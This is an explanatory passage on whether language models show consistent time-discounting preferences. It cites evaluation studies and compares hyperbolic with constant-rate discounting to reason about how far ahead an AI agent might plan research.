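Many models may have no stable discount rate. A consistent agent should become more willing to wait as the extra reward grows or the delay shrinks. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several trained to reason at length, did not follow this pattern. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a check that tells each model which interest rate to apply. A model that fails this check can't do the calculation, so its other answers are poor evidence of impatience. The main test asks the model to choose on behalf of a user, so even consistent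 answers might reflect its assumptions about what people want.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports such an explanation from one model. After the model answered a series of questions about money, someone asked how it knew, and it replied that it had no preference of its own and had estimated what a typical person would choose. Models' accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong, but this one is plausible because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. An agent might give human-like answers about money and still plan a software project as if a week's delay didn't matter.

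### From months to a thousand years

Discount rates measured over months are a poor guide to longer periods, even for a perfectly consistent agent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and other amounts after one to 60 months. Its answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, the kind in the *k* formula. On such a curve, the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. People's choices often follow this kind of curve too.

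Suppose two agents both value $100 due in 186 days at $77 now, but one discounts hyperbolically and the other at a constant rate. The hyperbolic agent values a dollar due in a thousand years at about 1/585 of a dollar now, while the constant-rate agent values it at about 1/10²²². The constant-rate agent has an effective horizon of about two years. The hyperbolic agent has no finite effective horizon, because its weights for future years add up without limit. The constant-rate agent would therefore do almost no long research, while the hyperbolic agent might do a great deal.

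The evidence from firms has a similar gap. Most firms are far from the physical limits on what they make, so we can't infer from their budgets how much research an agent would do near those limits.
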